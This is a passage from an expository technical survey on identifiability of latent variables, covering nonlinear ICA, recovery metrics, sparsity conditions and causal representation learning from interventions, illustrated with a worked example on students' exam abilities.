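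Moran and Aragam distinguish whether anyone can interpret a factor from whether it corresponds to a meaningful concept. Identifiability helps with the first question, because nobody can interpret a factor that changes between runs. It doesn't help with the second, because what counts as meaningful depends on the purpose. For example, "size" may be the size of an object, a file or a population. Researchers therefore often add information from outside the data, such as labels for the concepts they care about.

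### Several correct descriptions of one circuit

Joshi and colleagues argue that latent variables can be both identified and meaningful without being the one correct list of what lies behind the data. In their view, identifiability concerns the structure that the evidence fixes, and leaves open which things exist. Cartesian and polar coordinates, for instance, describe the same geometry with different numbers. The structure that the evidence fixes also depends on how we can interact with the system. For example, a magnetised iron filing looks and weighs the same as an unmagnetised one, but we can distinguish them with a magnet.

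Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, a paper by an overlapping group, give an example from physics. Current flows through a resistor while sensors record the circuit. Four quantities affect the readings: the temperature $T$, the resistance $R$, the current $I$ and the voltage $V$. Each can be measured by itself, but two laws connect them:

$$R = R_0\,(1 + \alpha(T - T_0)), \qquad V = IR$$

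Here $R_0$ is the resistance at a reference temperature $T_0$, and $\alpha$ is a property of the material. The two laws constrain the four quantities to two degrees of freedom, so only two of them can vary freely.

Suppose the resistance is 100 ohms at 20 degrees and $\alpha$ is 0.004 per degree. At 45 degrees, the resistance is 110 ohms, so a current of 0.1 amperes requires 11 volts. Someone who knows only the temperature and the current can work out the other two quantities, and so can someone who knows only the resistance and the voltage. As long as the current isn't zero, any pair is enough except temperature and resistance, which determine each other but not the current.

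A program that has never been given Ohm's law might find a variable that tracks the voltage. That variable is correct, even though the voltage follows from the current and the resistance. A list of voltage, current, resistance and temperature is also correct, and so is a list of only temperature and current. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level of description depends on the task, and that nobody can determine it from the learned variables alone.

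This tolerance has limits. The two models of private tutoring can't both be true, because tutors help in one and do harm in the other. The descriptions of the circuit are all true, and anyone who knows the two laws can translate between them. But the equations don't specify which quantity is free to respond to a change, and one has to know that to predict the change's effect. If a supply holds the current steady, heating the resistor raises the voltage, whereas if a battery holds the voltage steady, heating lowers the current.

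### How researchers score recovery

To test whether a method recovers latent variables, researchers usually run it on artificial data whose true factors they know. They then score how well the learned variables match the true factors, normally on a scale from 0 to 1. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on the subject published between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 25 used the mean correlation coefficient, nine used R-squared and two used DCI.

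The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average absolute correlation between true factors and learned variables, after pairing each factor with a different variable to make that average as high as possible. It is meant to test whether a model recovers the factors up to order and scale. A rank-based version also allows a nonlinear change to each variable, provided the change preserves or reverses the ranking of its values.

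R-squared is the share of each factor's variation that a regression on all the learned variables can explain, averaged over the factors. With a linear regression, it is suited to testing whether the factors are recovered up to a linear map, but it can't show whether each learned variable matches a single factor or mixes several.

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. One trains a predictor of each factor and records how important each learned variable is to it. Disentanglement is high if each variable matters for only one factor, completeness is high if each factor depends on only one variable, and informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are. For a learned variable $i$ and $d$ factors, the disentanglement score is

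$$D_i = 1 - \frac{H(p_i)}{\log d}$$

where $p_i$ is the way the variable's importance divides among the factors and $H$ is the entropy, which measures how evenly it divides. With two factors, a variable that matters for only one of them scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.53 and an even split scores 0. The overall score is an average in which important variables count for more.

The three scores can differ widely for the same recovered variables. Suppose the teacher's abilities are the true factors and a method recovers her colleague's variables instead. Each of these variables has a correlation of 0.71, in absolute value, with each ability, so the MCC is 0.71. R-squared is 1 because weighted sums of the variables give the abilities exactly. Disentanglement is 0 because each variable matters equally for both abilities. All three numbers are correct, but interpreting them requires knowing which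 class each score is based on.

Joshi and colleagues looked for cases in which the scores are wrong. They built the "learned" variables by hand, so they knew the right verdict in advance and could rule out poor training as the cause.

The first problem arises when the true factors are correlated. Suppose one learned variable is mathematical ability plus half of verbal ability, and the other is verbal ability plus half of mathematical ability. If the two abilities have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the MCC is

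$$\frac{1 + 0.5\rho}{\sqrt{1.25 + \rho}}$$

For unrelated abilities, this is 0.89. When the abilities have a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.99, although the variables are exactly as mixed as before. If students who are good at one thing are nearly always good at the other, any mixture of the two abilities closely resembles both. In the simulations, the MCC of mixed variables rose as high as 0.97. The disentanglement score instead fell almost to zero for even moderately mixed variables, which is misleading if a theorem guarantees recovery only up to a linear map. R-squared was unaffected by the correlation.

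Small samples also cause false positives. With half as many variables as samples, the MCC was 0.83 even when the learned variables were random numbers unrelated to the factors. Some random variables correlate with a factor by chance, and the pairing selects the strongest of these correlations. For $m$ variables and $n$ samples, the largest chance correlation is roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln m / n}$. This gives 0.48 for 10 variables and 20 samples, and the paper attributes the higher scores in its simulations partly to the small samples.

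The paper's formula suggests that the chance MCC depends far more on the number of samples than on $m/n$, although the paper's rule of thumb is to distrust the MCC once $m/n$ exceeds 0.1. For a language model with 4,096 numbers per activation and 400 samples, $m/n$ is about 10, yet the formula gives a chance score of only about 0.2. The paper's other recommendation, to compute the score for random variables with the same $m$ and $n$ and report it beside the real one, is safer.

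Some scores can also stay high when a method loses most of the factors. If a method recovers one of ten independent factors perfectly and drops the other nine, the MCC is 1, because it counts only the matched pair. Joshi and colleagues prove that disentanglement and completeness also approach 1 as the sample grows, since a lost factor has no important variables and so gets no weight in the average. Their reports of the simulations are inconsistent. In one, disentanglement is perfect after nine of ten factors are lost, but in another it declines steadily as factors are lost. The proof assumes that all importances for a lost factor are close to zero, so software that rescales them to add up to 1 would give a different result. R-squared does reflect the loss, falling to about 0.1 when only one of the ten factors is recovered.

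The circuit shows that a method can leave out a factor without losing information if the other factors determine it. If the missing factor is the cube of another, R-squared and disentanglement both stay near 1. But if it depends on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance, the scores fall as if information had been lost. None of the scores tested detected this kind of redundancy.

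More difficulties arise when learned variables outnumber factors, as they usually do for features taken from language models. For example, an angle can be stored as its sine and cosine, which together determine it, although neither does alone. The MCC for such codes was about 0.85 with two variables per factor and about 0.65 with ten, even though every factor could still be fully recovered. For thoroughly mixed variables, the disentanglement score rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of variables per factor grew from 1.5 to ten. All these variables were artificial, so the results show that such errors are possible, but not how often they affect published scores.

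Combining several scores helps show which ambiguities remain in the recovered factors. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds a measure of explicitness, which is high if a simple predictor can recover the factors. If informativeness and explicitness are perfect, the factors are recovered up to a linear map. If disentanglement, completeness and informativeness are perfect, they are recovered up to order and a separate transformation of each factor, and if all four scores are perfect, up to order and sign.

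Mueller and colleagues applied these measures to sparse autoencoders for two small language models, using generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Every measure was high except completeness, because each concept was spread over several features. When the team steered the model with the top feature for a concept, several other concepts often changed as well, even though most features responded to only one concept.

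## Recovering latent variables from side information and structure

The teacher and her colleague couldn't settle on one pair of axes because normally distributed abilities form a round cloud. Suppose instead that the two abilities are still independent, but each takes every value between −1.73 and 1.73 equally often (this range keeps the variance at 1). The students now fill a square when we plot them as before. The colleague's axes are at 45 degrees to the teacher's, so on those axes the same students fill a diamond.

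In the square, knowing a student's mathematical ability doesn't help predict her verbal ability, but in the diamond, her general ability limits how large her contrast between words and numbers can be. A student with the highest possible general ability, 2.45, must be at the top in both subjects, so her contrast is exactly 0. A student of average general ability can have any contrast between −2.45 and 2.45. The colleague's variables are therefore dependent, although their correlation is still zero. We can measure this dependence by averaging the product of their squares, $w_1^2 w_2^2$, over all students. The average is 1 for independent variables with variance 1, but 0.4 for the colleague's variables. With bell curves, it would have been 1 at every angle.

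Linear independent component analysis (linear ICA) uses this difference. The analyst first rescales and combines the marks so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1, which leaves only the angle unknown. The analyst then looks for the angle that makes the coordinates independent. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so the order and signs of the abilities remain undetermined, as do their units. Lyu and Fu (2022), in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, restate the classical result that linear ICA recovers latent variables up to order and scale. The result requires that at most one of the variables is normal. In the exam example, one could also read the loadings off a plot of the marks, because the students fill a parallelogram whose sides run in the directions (3, 1) and (1, 3), the effects of the two abilities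 in the teacher's model.

The school can partly check these assumptions. If the marks aren't normally distributed, at least one ability isn't either. If no angle makes the coordinates independent, then the abilities are dependent or the marks are not weighted sums of them. Finding a suitable angle doesn't prove that the mixing is linear, since Darmois's construction gives curved alternatives for any data. If the abilities are only slightly non-normal, the school needs many students to detect it. If the average above were 0.95 at 45 degrees instead of 0.4, it would need more than 10,000 to distinguish that average reliably from 1.

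### Comparing several schools

When the mixing function may be nonlinear, independence alone does not determine the latent variables. The usual remedy is to also observe an auxiliary variable, such as time, class or site, that is associated with changes in the latent variables. Suppose several schools set the same exams. Students' abilities are distributed differently at each school, but the exams turn abilities into marks the same way. Redefining the abilities in a way that keeps them independent at one school will usually make them dependent at another.

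*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019), by Khemakhem, Kingma, Monti and Hyvärinen, contains the best-known theorem of this kind. It assumes that the observations are $x = f(z) + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has a known distribution and doesn't depend on the latent variables or the school. Given the school $u$, the $n$ latent variables are independent, with density

$$p(z \mid u) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{Q_i(z_i)}{Z_i(u)} \exp\left(\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{ij}(z_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u)\right)$$

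The functions $Q_i$ and $T_{ij}$ are the same at every school, and only the weights $\lambda_{ij}$ change. The factor $Z_i$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If ability is normally distributed and its mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ both vary between schools, then $k$ is 2, the functions $T_{ij}$ are $z$ and $z^2$, and their weights are $\mu/v$ and $-1/(2v)$.

The theorem has four conditions.

1. The characteristic function of the noise, a transform of its distribution, is zero almost nowhere. This allows an analyst to remove the effect of noise from the distribution of marks.
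2. The mixing function $f$ is injective, so different combinations of latent variables never give the same output.
3. The functions $T_{ij}$ are differentiable almost everywhere, and for each latent variable they are linearly independent on every set of positive size.
4. There are $nk + 1$ schools, $u_0$ to $u_{nk}$, for which the differences $\lambda(u_l) - \lambda(u_0)$ form an invertible matrix with $nk$ rows and columns.

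If two such models fit the data perfectly, with latent variables $z$ and $\hat z$, then

$$T(z) = A\,\hat T(\hat z) + c$$

for some invertible matrix $A$ and constant vector $c$. The only freedom that remains is a linear map between the functions $T$.

The proof compares log densities. Once the noise is gone, the density of the marks at each school is

$$\log p(x \mid u) = \log p(z \mid u) + \log \lvert \det J(x) \rvert, \qquad z = f^{-1}(x)$$

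Here $J$ is the Jacobian of $f^{-1}$, which describes how much the inverse mixing function stretches the space around $x$. Nobody knows the Jacobian, and this is what leaves room for constructions like Darmois's. But it is the same at every school, so it disappears when we subtract the equation for one school from that for another:

$$\log p(x \mid u_l) - \log p(x \mid u_0) = \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}(z_i)\,\big[\lambda_{ij}(u_l) - \lambda_{ij}(u_0)\big] + b_l$$

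The functions $Q_i$ disappear too, and $b_l$ doesn't depend on the marks. The left side involves only observable distributions, so any two models that fit must agree on the right side. This gives $nk$ linear equations for the $nk$ quantities $T_{ij}(z_i)$. The equations have a unique solution because the matrix of differences is invertible.

In a second theorem, for $k$ of at least 2, Khemakhem and colleagues show that the matrix $A$ can't mix different latent variables, provided that the functions $T_{ij}$ are twice differentiable and $f$ has all its second-order cross derivatives. This holds for normally distributed abilities because both $z_1$ and $z_1^2$ must be weighted sums of $\hat z_1$, $\hat z_2$, $\hat z_1^2$, $\hat z_2^2$ and a constant. If $z_1$ contained both $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$, its square would contain the product $\hat z_1 \hat z_2$, which isn't one of these terms. If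 $z_1$ contained $\hat z_1^2$ or $\hat z_2^2$, its square would contain a fourth power, which isn't one either. So $z_1$ can only be a rescaled and shifted copy of one recovered variable.

### Five schools for two abilities

With two abilities whose means and variances both change, $nk$ is 4, so the theorem requires five schools. The following five differ enough to satisfy it.

| School | Mathematical ability: mean, variance | Verbal ability: mean, variance | Weights minus those of school 0 |
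|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | none |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | (0, 0.25, 0, 0) |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | (0, 0, 0, 0.25) |

No difference in the last column is a weighted sum of the others, so the matrix is invertible. If verbal ability at school 4 had a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, the difference would be (0, 0, 2, 0), which is twice that of school 3, and the matrix would not be invertible. Even a hundred schools wouldn't satisfy the condition if verbal ability had the same variance in all of them. Five suitable schools are sufficient, but the theorem doesn't show that four must fail.

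If only the means change, $k$ is 1 and three schools can meet the four conditions, but the abilities remain mixed. Suppose both abilities are normal with variance 1 at every school. Rotating them gives independent normal variables that also have variance 1 at every school, with rotated means. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that a linear mixture remains in this case, however many schools there are. (For $k = 1$, their theorem on separating the latent variables requires functions $T_{i1}$ that both rise and fall, and a mixing function with continuous first derivatives.) Comparing schools removes the nonlinearity, but the teacher still has to choose an angle, as in her original problem. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* suggests using linear ICA to separate the remaining mixture. That works only if the abilities, pooled over all the schools, are independent and at most one is normal.

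An earlier theorem by Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, which Lyu and Fu restate, does not assume the exponential formula. It requires $2D + 1$ conditions for $D$ latent variables, again five for two abilities, and the first and second derivatives of the log densities must vary enough across these conditions. It recovers the latent variables up to their order and a separate transformation of each. The accompanying method trains a neural network to distinguish real pairs of marks and schools from pairs with a randomly drawn school. With unlimited data, the best such network computes $\log p(x \mid u) - \log p(x)$, in which the Jacobian cancels as before.

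### Checking the assumptions with limited data

Data from a sixth school could test the model with two normal abilities. If the model is right, the difference in log density between the sixth school and school 0 must be a weighted sum of the four earlier differences and a constant. If it isn't, the abilities are dependent within a school, one school's exam works differently, or the abilities aren't normal, but the test wouldn't show which. The test also couldn't establish that the mixing function is injective, because students with different abilities and identical marks look the same in the records. The theorem doesn't cover yes-or-no answers or word counts, because a correction to the paper withdrew its extension to discrete observations.

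There is no general guarantee for abilities that are slightly dependent within each school. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, write that researchers can rarely verify assumptions like these, and that most of the existing guarantees break down under even mild violations. More is known about schools that barely differ. Lyu and Fu prove a bound for the method that recognises real pairs, of the form

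$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\gamma \rVert^2 \le \frac{C}{\sigma_*^2}\left(R_N + \nu + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}\right)^{1/2}$$

The error $\hat\gamma$ consists of mixed second derivatives of the true latent variables with respect to two recovered ones. These are zero if each true variable depends on only one recovered variable. They are also zero if a true variable is a sum of two recovered variables, so $\hat\gamma$ alone cannot detect this kind of mixing. But the equations behind the proof also contain products of the first derivatives, which rule out such sums.

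On the right, $N$ is the number of samples and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The term $R_N$ grows with the complexity of the network and shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, while $\nu$ is the error that even the best network of the chosen size would make. The constants $C$ and $\alpha$ depend on the network and problem. The term $\sigma_*$ is close to zero when the schools are nearly alike. If the variances in the table rose only to 1.1 instead of 2, the bound would be about 30 times weaker. Even with a negligible $\nu$, halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data. The bound describes a worst case and its constants are unknown, so a school can't use it to decide how many students to test.

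In simulations with two latent variables and five time segments, recovery improved as Lyu and Fu widened the network from 4 to 64 units per layer and then got worse, as the bound suggests. They saw a similar pattern when they used latent variables from recordings of brain activity to predict whether a person's eyes were open. But the true latent variables in those recordings are unknown, so this only shows that the recovered ones were useful for this prediction.

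*Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Jiang, 2026) claims a much faster rate, with the error halving each time the amount of data quadruples. The argument is unsound because it assumes only that the distributions differ between schools. Normally distributed abilities whose means shift between schools satisfy that assumption, yet no amount of data can determine their axes. The experiments don't support the rate either. With ten latent variables and 5,000 samples, Jiang reports an error of 0.10 in one experiment and between 0.53 and 0.65 in another.

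### Dependence over time

Time can serve as the auxiliary variable if the analyst divides a recording into segments with different distributions. The order of the observations can help even when the distributions don't change. Suppose the teacher follows her students from term to term, and that each ability has variance 1 and develops independently of the other. Mathematical ability has a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive terms, and verbal ability has a correlation of 0.3. In her colleague's model, the covariance between general ability this term and the contrast next term is (0.3 − 0.9)/2 = −0.3. The teacher's axes are the only ones along which neither variable helps to predict the other's future. This determines the angle for linear mixing, even if both abilities are normal.

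The method fails if both abilities persist equally, because the covariance is then zero at every angle. An analyst can detect this by estimating the persistence of the recovered variables. If the abilities persist almost equally, the method again needs a large sample. With correlations of 0.62 and 0.58, the covariance would be only −0.02, and distinguishing that from zero would take tens of thousands of observations.

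Curved mixing needs richer dynamics than linear mixing. If today's ability is normal and depends on yesterday's only through its mean, then yesterday's value acts like a school that shifts means but not variances. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* classifies such processes as order 1, which leaves a linear mixture. The analyst could then resolve it by comparing persistence over time, as in the linear case. Using temporal structure requires no labels, but one has to assume that the latent variables don't influence each other from one moment to the next. If practice in reading later improves a student's mathematics, the teacher's axes will show a dependence over time, and the method may recover different axes.

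### Restricting the mixing function

Some theorems need neither labels nor time. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the population consists of hidden groups, as if the students came from several schools and nobody had recorded which, and that the latent variables are normally distributed within each group. It also assumes that the mixing function is an invertible, piecewise linear neural network. Under these assumptions the latent variables are identifiable up to a linear map, and under slightly stronger ones, up to order, scale and shift.

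These assumptions are hard to test with finite data. A mixture of normal distributions with enough groups can approximate almost any smooth distribution, and a network with enough straight pieces can approximate almost any smooth curve. A model of the same kind with thoroughly mixed latent variables can therefore fit nearly as well as the true one. The theorem rules out an exactly equal fit, but a real data set can't always distinguish an equal fit from a slightly worse one.

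Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, ask directly what happens when an assumption is slightly wrong. They start from local isometries, which bend a space without stretching it, as when someone rolls up a sheet of paper. If the mixing function is close to a local isometry, the latent variables are identifiable up to a linear map and small errors. They then consider

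$$x = As + h(s)$$

where $s$ contains the independent latent variables, $A$ is an invertible matrix and $h$ is a small disturbance. An exam on which the best students are squeezed together just below full marks might fit this description. Here an analyst can recover both $A$ and the latent variables approximately. Together the two results cover nonlinear ICA with almost isometric mixing, so a small violation of this assumption does only limited damage.

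Researchers can sometimes refute the assumption of isometry. If there are more observed variables than latent variables, the possible observations form a surface. A sheet of paper can't be wrapped around a ball without stretching or creasing, so a surface curved like a ball rules out a local isometry. A surface shaped like a rolled-up sheet is consistent with a local isometry but doesn't prove one, because the mixing function might have stretched the sheet before rolling it.

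### Few links between latent and observed variables

The teacher's assumption that verbal ability has no effect on physics marks was a crude case of sparse dependence. More exams allow weaker assumptions. Suppose that physics depends on mathematical and verbal ability, history on verbal ability and memory, and chemistry on mathematical ability and memory. Each pair of exams has exactly one ability in common, and this pattern of overlaps identifies all three latent variables, although no exam measures just one of them. The older anchor condition would require, for each ability, at least two exams that depend on that ability alone.

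Zheng and colleagues call their condition "sufficient diversity". It allows latent variables to be identified from differences between exams as well as overlaps. If chemistry also drew on verbal ability, and so depended on all three latent variables, the condition would still hold. Mathematical ability would be identified as the variable that affects physics but not history, and memory as the one that affects history but not physics. Partial recovery is possible when the condition fails. For example, if two science papers both depend on mathematical and spatial ability, and no other exam depends on either, these two abilities may stay mixed with each other, but not with the verbal ability behind the history paper.

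The proofs assume a smooth, invertible mixing function and a positive density everywhere. Among the models that fit, the analyst must choose one with no more links than the true process. Zheng and colleagues stress that this is a rule for fitting, so the true process may have many links. But the rule alone is not enough to recover the true latent variables. Because the theorem allows latent variables to be correlated, an analyst could treat the three exam marks as the latent variables. That model fits perfectly with three links, one per exam, while the true one has six.

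An assumption called sufficient nonlinearity excludes it. This assumption requires the effects of the latent variables to vary enough from student to student, and it restricts how the true and fitted models may be related. Zheng and colleagues compare part of it to the common assumption that real dependencies don't cancel each other out. The theorem therefore relies much less on labels, but it relies instead on an assumption that is harder to picture and can't be checked from the marks.

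In their simulations, the mean correlation coefficient was high only for data that satisfied the diversity condition, and low when every observation depended on every latent variable. They also added a penalty on dependence to existing methods for images with known factors. One method's disentanglement score on pictures of simple shapes rose from 0.48 to 0.58, but another method's score on a different data set fell from 0.68 to 0.67. The penalty adds up the sizes of the dependencies, whereas the theorem concerns their number, so in practice a weak but real link may disappear from the fitted model.

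In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to concepts at several levels, such as a bicycle and its wheels, frame and handlebars. If few links join the levels and several other conditions hold, the concepts are identifiable up to their order and a separate transformation of each. They assume that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data, which can't be confirmed from the data. They then use sparsity penalties to extract concept graphs from image generators and steer the generated images. Successful steering shows that a concept has an effect inside the generator, but there is no list of true concepts to compare the extracted ones with.

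### Counting latent variables and measuring distances

An analyst can also settle for knowing how many latent variables connect two groups of measurements. Suppose one ability accounts for every link between two physics papers and two history papers, with loadings of 2 and 1 in physics and 3 and 1 in history. If its variance is 1, the covariances between the groups are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 6 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

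The rows are proportional, so the matrix has rank 1. If two separate abilities linked the groups, the rank would usually be 2. In *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) extend this test to nonlinear relationships by replacing the covariances with mixed second derivatives of the log density of the marks. The rank of the new matrix equals the smallest number of latent variables that account for all dependence between the groups, if each group carries information about all of those variables. The mixing function doesn't have to be invertible.

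For fixed marks, the slope of their log density given the latent variables must be linear in the latent variables. This condition holds for some strongly curved relationships, such as $x = e^{z + \varepsilon}$ with normal noise, and holds approximately when there is little noise or only moderate curvature. Li and colleagues bound the error when the condition holds only approximately. If the marks confine the latent variables to a region half as wide, the main part of the bound shrinks about eightfold. In real data no singular value is exactly zero, so the count depends on a threshold, which Li and colleagues set by resampling the data.

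Distances are another modest target. Suppose one model gives three students ability scores of 1, 2 and 3 and multiplies by ten to get marks of 10, 20 and 30. Another gives them 1, 4 and 9 and multiplies the square root by ten. The gaps between the scores differ, but the gaps between the predicted marks are 10 and 10 in both. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, apply this to models with many latent variables. They join two latent points by a path, turn each point on the path into an observation, and measure the length of the result. The distance is the length of the shortest such path:

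$$d(z_a, z_b) = \min_{\gamma} \int_0^1 \lVert J_f(\gamma(t))\,\gamma'(t) \rVert \, dt$$

Here $J_f$ is the Jacobian of the mixing function and $\gamma$ is a path from $z_a$ to $z_b$. A reparametrization changes the coordinates of the path but not the observations along it, so the distance stays the same. Angles and volumes are identifiable for the same reason. Straight-line distances between latent points are identifiable only if the surface of possible observations is flat.

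The proof requires a bounded latent space, an injective mixing function that doesn't flatten any direction, and that the models being compared produce the same surface of observations. An analyst can check for flattened directions after training. Some models are injective by design, but ordinary variational autoencoders may not be. To test the method, Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models with different random seeds and compared the distances between the same 100 pairs of images. The method's distances varied less between models than straight-line distances did, both on handwritten digits and on photographs of faces, although the mixing function for the faces might not have been injective.

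These distances depend on the units of the observations. If the school marked history out of 1,000 and physics out of 100, history marks would dominate the distances. All the runs may also have learned the same wrong surface. And because distances don't identify axes, the teacher can't use them to work out what would happen to a student if only their mathematical ability improved.

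## Recovering causal variables from interventions and changing conditions

Many of the theorems so far assume that the latent variables are independent, at least among students at the same school. But a student who reads well may learn more from a mathematics textbook, so reading ability may influence mathematical ability. Causal representation learning tries to recover the latent variables together with their causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to the others it directly affects.

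Finding the arrows is hard even for someone who can observe the variables. As Moran and Aragam point out, one can always write the joint probability of two dependent variables in two ways:

$$p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b \mid a) = p(b)\,p(a \mid b)$$

The middle expression corresponds to an arrow from $a$ to $b$, and the one on the right to an arrow from $b$ to $a$. Researchers therefore look for interventions, which are changes someone makes to the system. For example, biologists can switch off a chosen gene in some cells and compare the activity of every gene with its activity in untreated cells. They change a gene, which they can observe, to learn about the underlying biological processes, which they can't.

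### A programme that changes one ability

Suppose some students join a programme of extra lessons that raises the variance of their mathematical ability from 1 to 4, because the keenest students gain most. It doesn't affect verbal ability. An analyst knows that the programme changed only one of two independent abilities, but not which one or by how much. With the teacher's loadings, the covariance matrices of the marks without and with the programme are

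$$\Sigma_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 6 \\ 6 & 10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 37 & 15 \\ 15 & 13 \end{pmatrix}$$

and their difference is

$$\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 27 & 9 \\ 9 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = 3 \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both rows are multiples of (3, 1), so the difference has rank one. The contribution of the unchanged ability has cancelled, leaving only that of the ability that changed. The analyst learns that this ability affects physics three times as strongly as history.

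To find the size of the loadings, write them as $c\,(3, 1)$ and subtract this ability's contribution from $\Sigma_0$. The remainder must come from the other ability alone, so it must also have rank one, and its determinant must be zero:

$$(10 - 9c^2)(10 - c^2) - (6 - 3c^2)^2 = 64\,(1 - c^2) = 0$$

Hence $c^2 = 1$, and the new variance is 4. The remainder is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 3 & 9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

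which gives the other ability's loadings, 1 and 3. The calculation uses only variances and covariances, so it works even if both abilities follow a bell curve. (It leaves out luck, which would cancel in the difference but not in the later steps.)

The teacher's colleague can still describe the new marks in terms of general ability and a contrast, but she would have to say that the programme raised the variance of both from 1 to 2.5 and gave them a covariance of −1.5. If we know that the programme changed only one variable, we can rule out her model.

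As in linear ICA, the signs are undetermined and the scale is set by convention, here by giving each ability a variance of 1 without the programme. The marks also don't determine what the variable represents. The analyst has found whatever the programme changed and calls it mathematical ability because the lessons were in mathematics, but the variable would be students' confidence in exams if that was what the lessons mainly affected.

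### When one ability influences the other

The calculation also assumed that the abilities don't influence each other, and the programme can't confirm this. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, give an example in which two latent variables affect each other in one model but not in another, and both models fit the data with and without an intervention. Here is a similar rival to the teacher's model, with $m$ for mathematical ability, $v$ for verbal ability and $r$ for the part of verbal ability that doesn't come from mathematics:

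$$v = \tfrac{1}{3}m + r, \qquad x_1 = \tfrac{8}{3}m + v, \qquad x_2 = 3v$$

Substituting for $v$ gives $x_1 = 3m + r$ and $x_2 = m + 3r$. If $r$ is independent of $m$ and has variance 1, these equations match the teacher's model for any change in $m$. The two models still imply different causal effects. If a tutor kept a student's verbal ability fixed, extra mathematics would raise her history mark in the teacher's model but not in the rival.

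A second programme, this time for verbal ability, can distinguish them if it is a perfect intervention, one that removes the influence of the variable's usual causes. Suppose it makes verbal ability independent of mathematical ability and gives it a variance of 4. The change in the covariance matrix is then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 9 \\ 9 & 27 \end{pmatrix} \ \text{in the teacher's model}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 6 \\ 6 & 26 \end{pmatrix} \ \text{in the rival}$$

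The teacher's matrix has rank one and the rival's has rank two. But a soft intervention, which changes a variable without cutting it off from its causes, may not distinguish the two models. If the programme only raised the variance of $r$ to 4, both models would predict the teacher's matrix.

### How many interventions are enough

Squires and colleagues extend this reasoning to $d$ latent variables that are linear functions of their causes plus independent noise. The measurements must be linear mixtures of the latent variables, and there must be at least $d$ of them. One perfect intervention on each latent variable, together with data from the undisturbed system, identifies the causal graph and, up to order and scale, the variables. The analyst doesn't need to know which variable each intervention changed. In the worst case, fewer than $d$ single-variable interventions aren't enough.

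The proof compares inverse covariance matrices. The difference between the matrices has rank one if an intervention changes a variable with no causes among the latent variables, and rank two otherwise. An analyst can therefore find the variables at the top of the graph first and work downwards. With soft interventions, the analyst can learn only which variables lie upstream of which, and can't tell a direct effect from one that passes through another variable.

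When latent variables outnumber measurements, as with three abilities and two exams, covariances no longer contain enough information. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) shows that one perfect intervention per latent variable still suffices if the analyst also uses higher-order statistics of non-normal data.

A drawback of all these results is that they require changing one variable at a time without knowing what the variables are. Squires and colleagues imagine treating cells with different drugs, each of which disrupts a single mechanism. They accept that many drugs disrupt more than one, suggest filtering those out, and provide a statistical test of whether data fit the assumption. Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, add that even someone who can target one variable may be unable to cut it off from its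 causes.

Intervening on several variables at once can reduce the number of interventions needed. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, require that, for any two latent variables, one intervention changes the first but not the second and another does the reverse. Four programmes can achieve this for six abilities, if a different pair of programmes changes each ability. The number of interventions then grows only with the logarithm of the number of latent variables, and the targets can again be unknown. However, the experiment is demanding. In their model, an intervention removes all variation in its targets, and the analyst has to observe every condition at two noise levels, with a different ratio between the levels for each latent variable. Lee and colleagues also guarantee that their estimates approach the true graph and variables as the sample grows, which identifiability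 alone doesn't ensure.

### Curved mixing functions

When the mixing function is curved, comparing data with and without an intervention cancels out the function's unknown stretching, just as comparing schools does. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the latent variables have linear relations and normal noise. The comparison then leaves a linear problem of the kind that Squires and colleagues solved, and one perfect intervention on each latent variable again identifies the variables up to order and scale.

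von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, also drop the assumption of linear relations, but require two different perfect interventions on each latent variable. For example, suppose that one mathematics programme gives its students an average ability of 0 and another gives its students an average of 1, both with a normal distribution of variance 1. Everything else about the students is the same, so

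$$\log p_2(x) - \log p_1(x) = m - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

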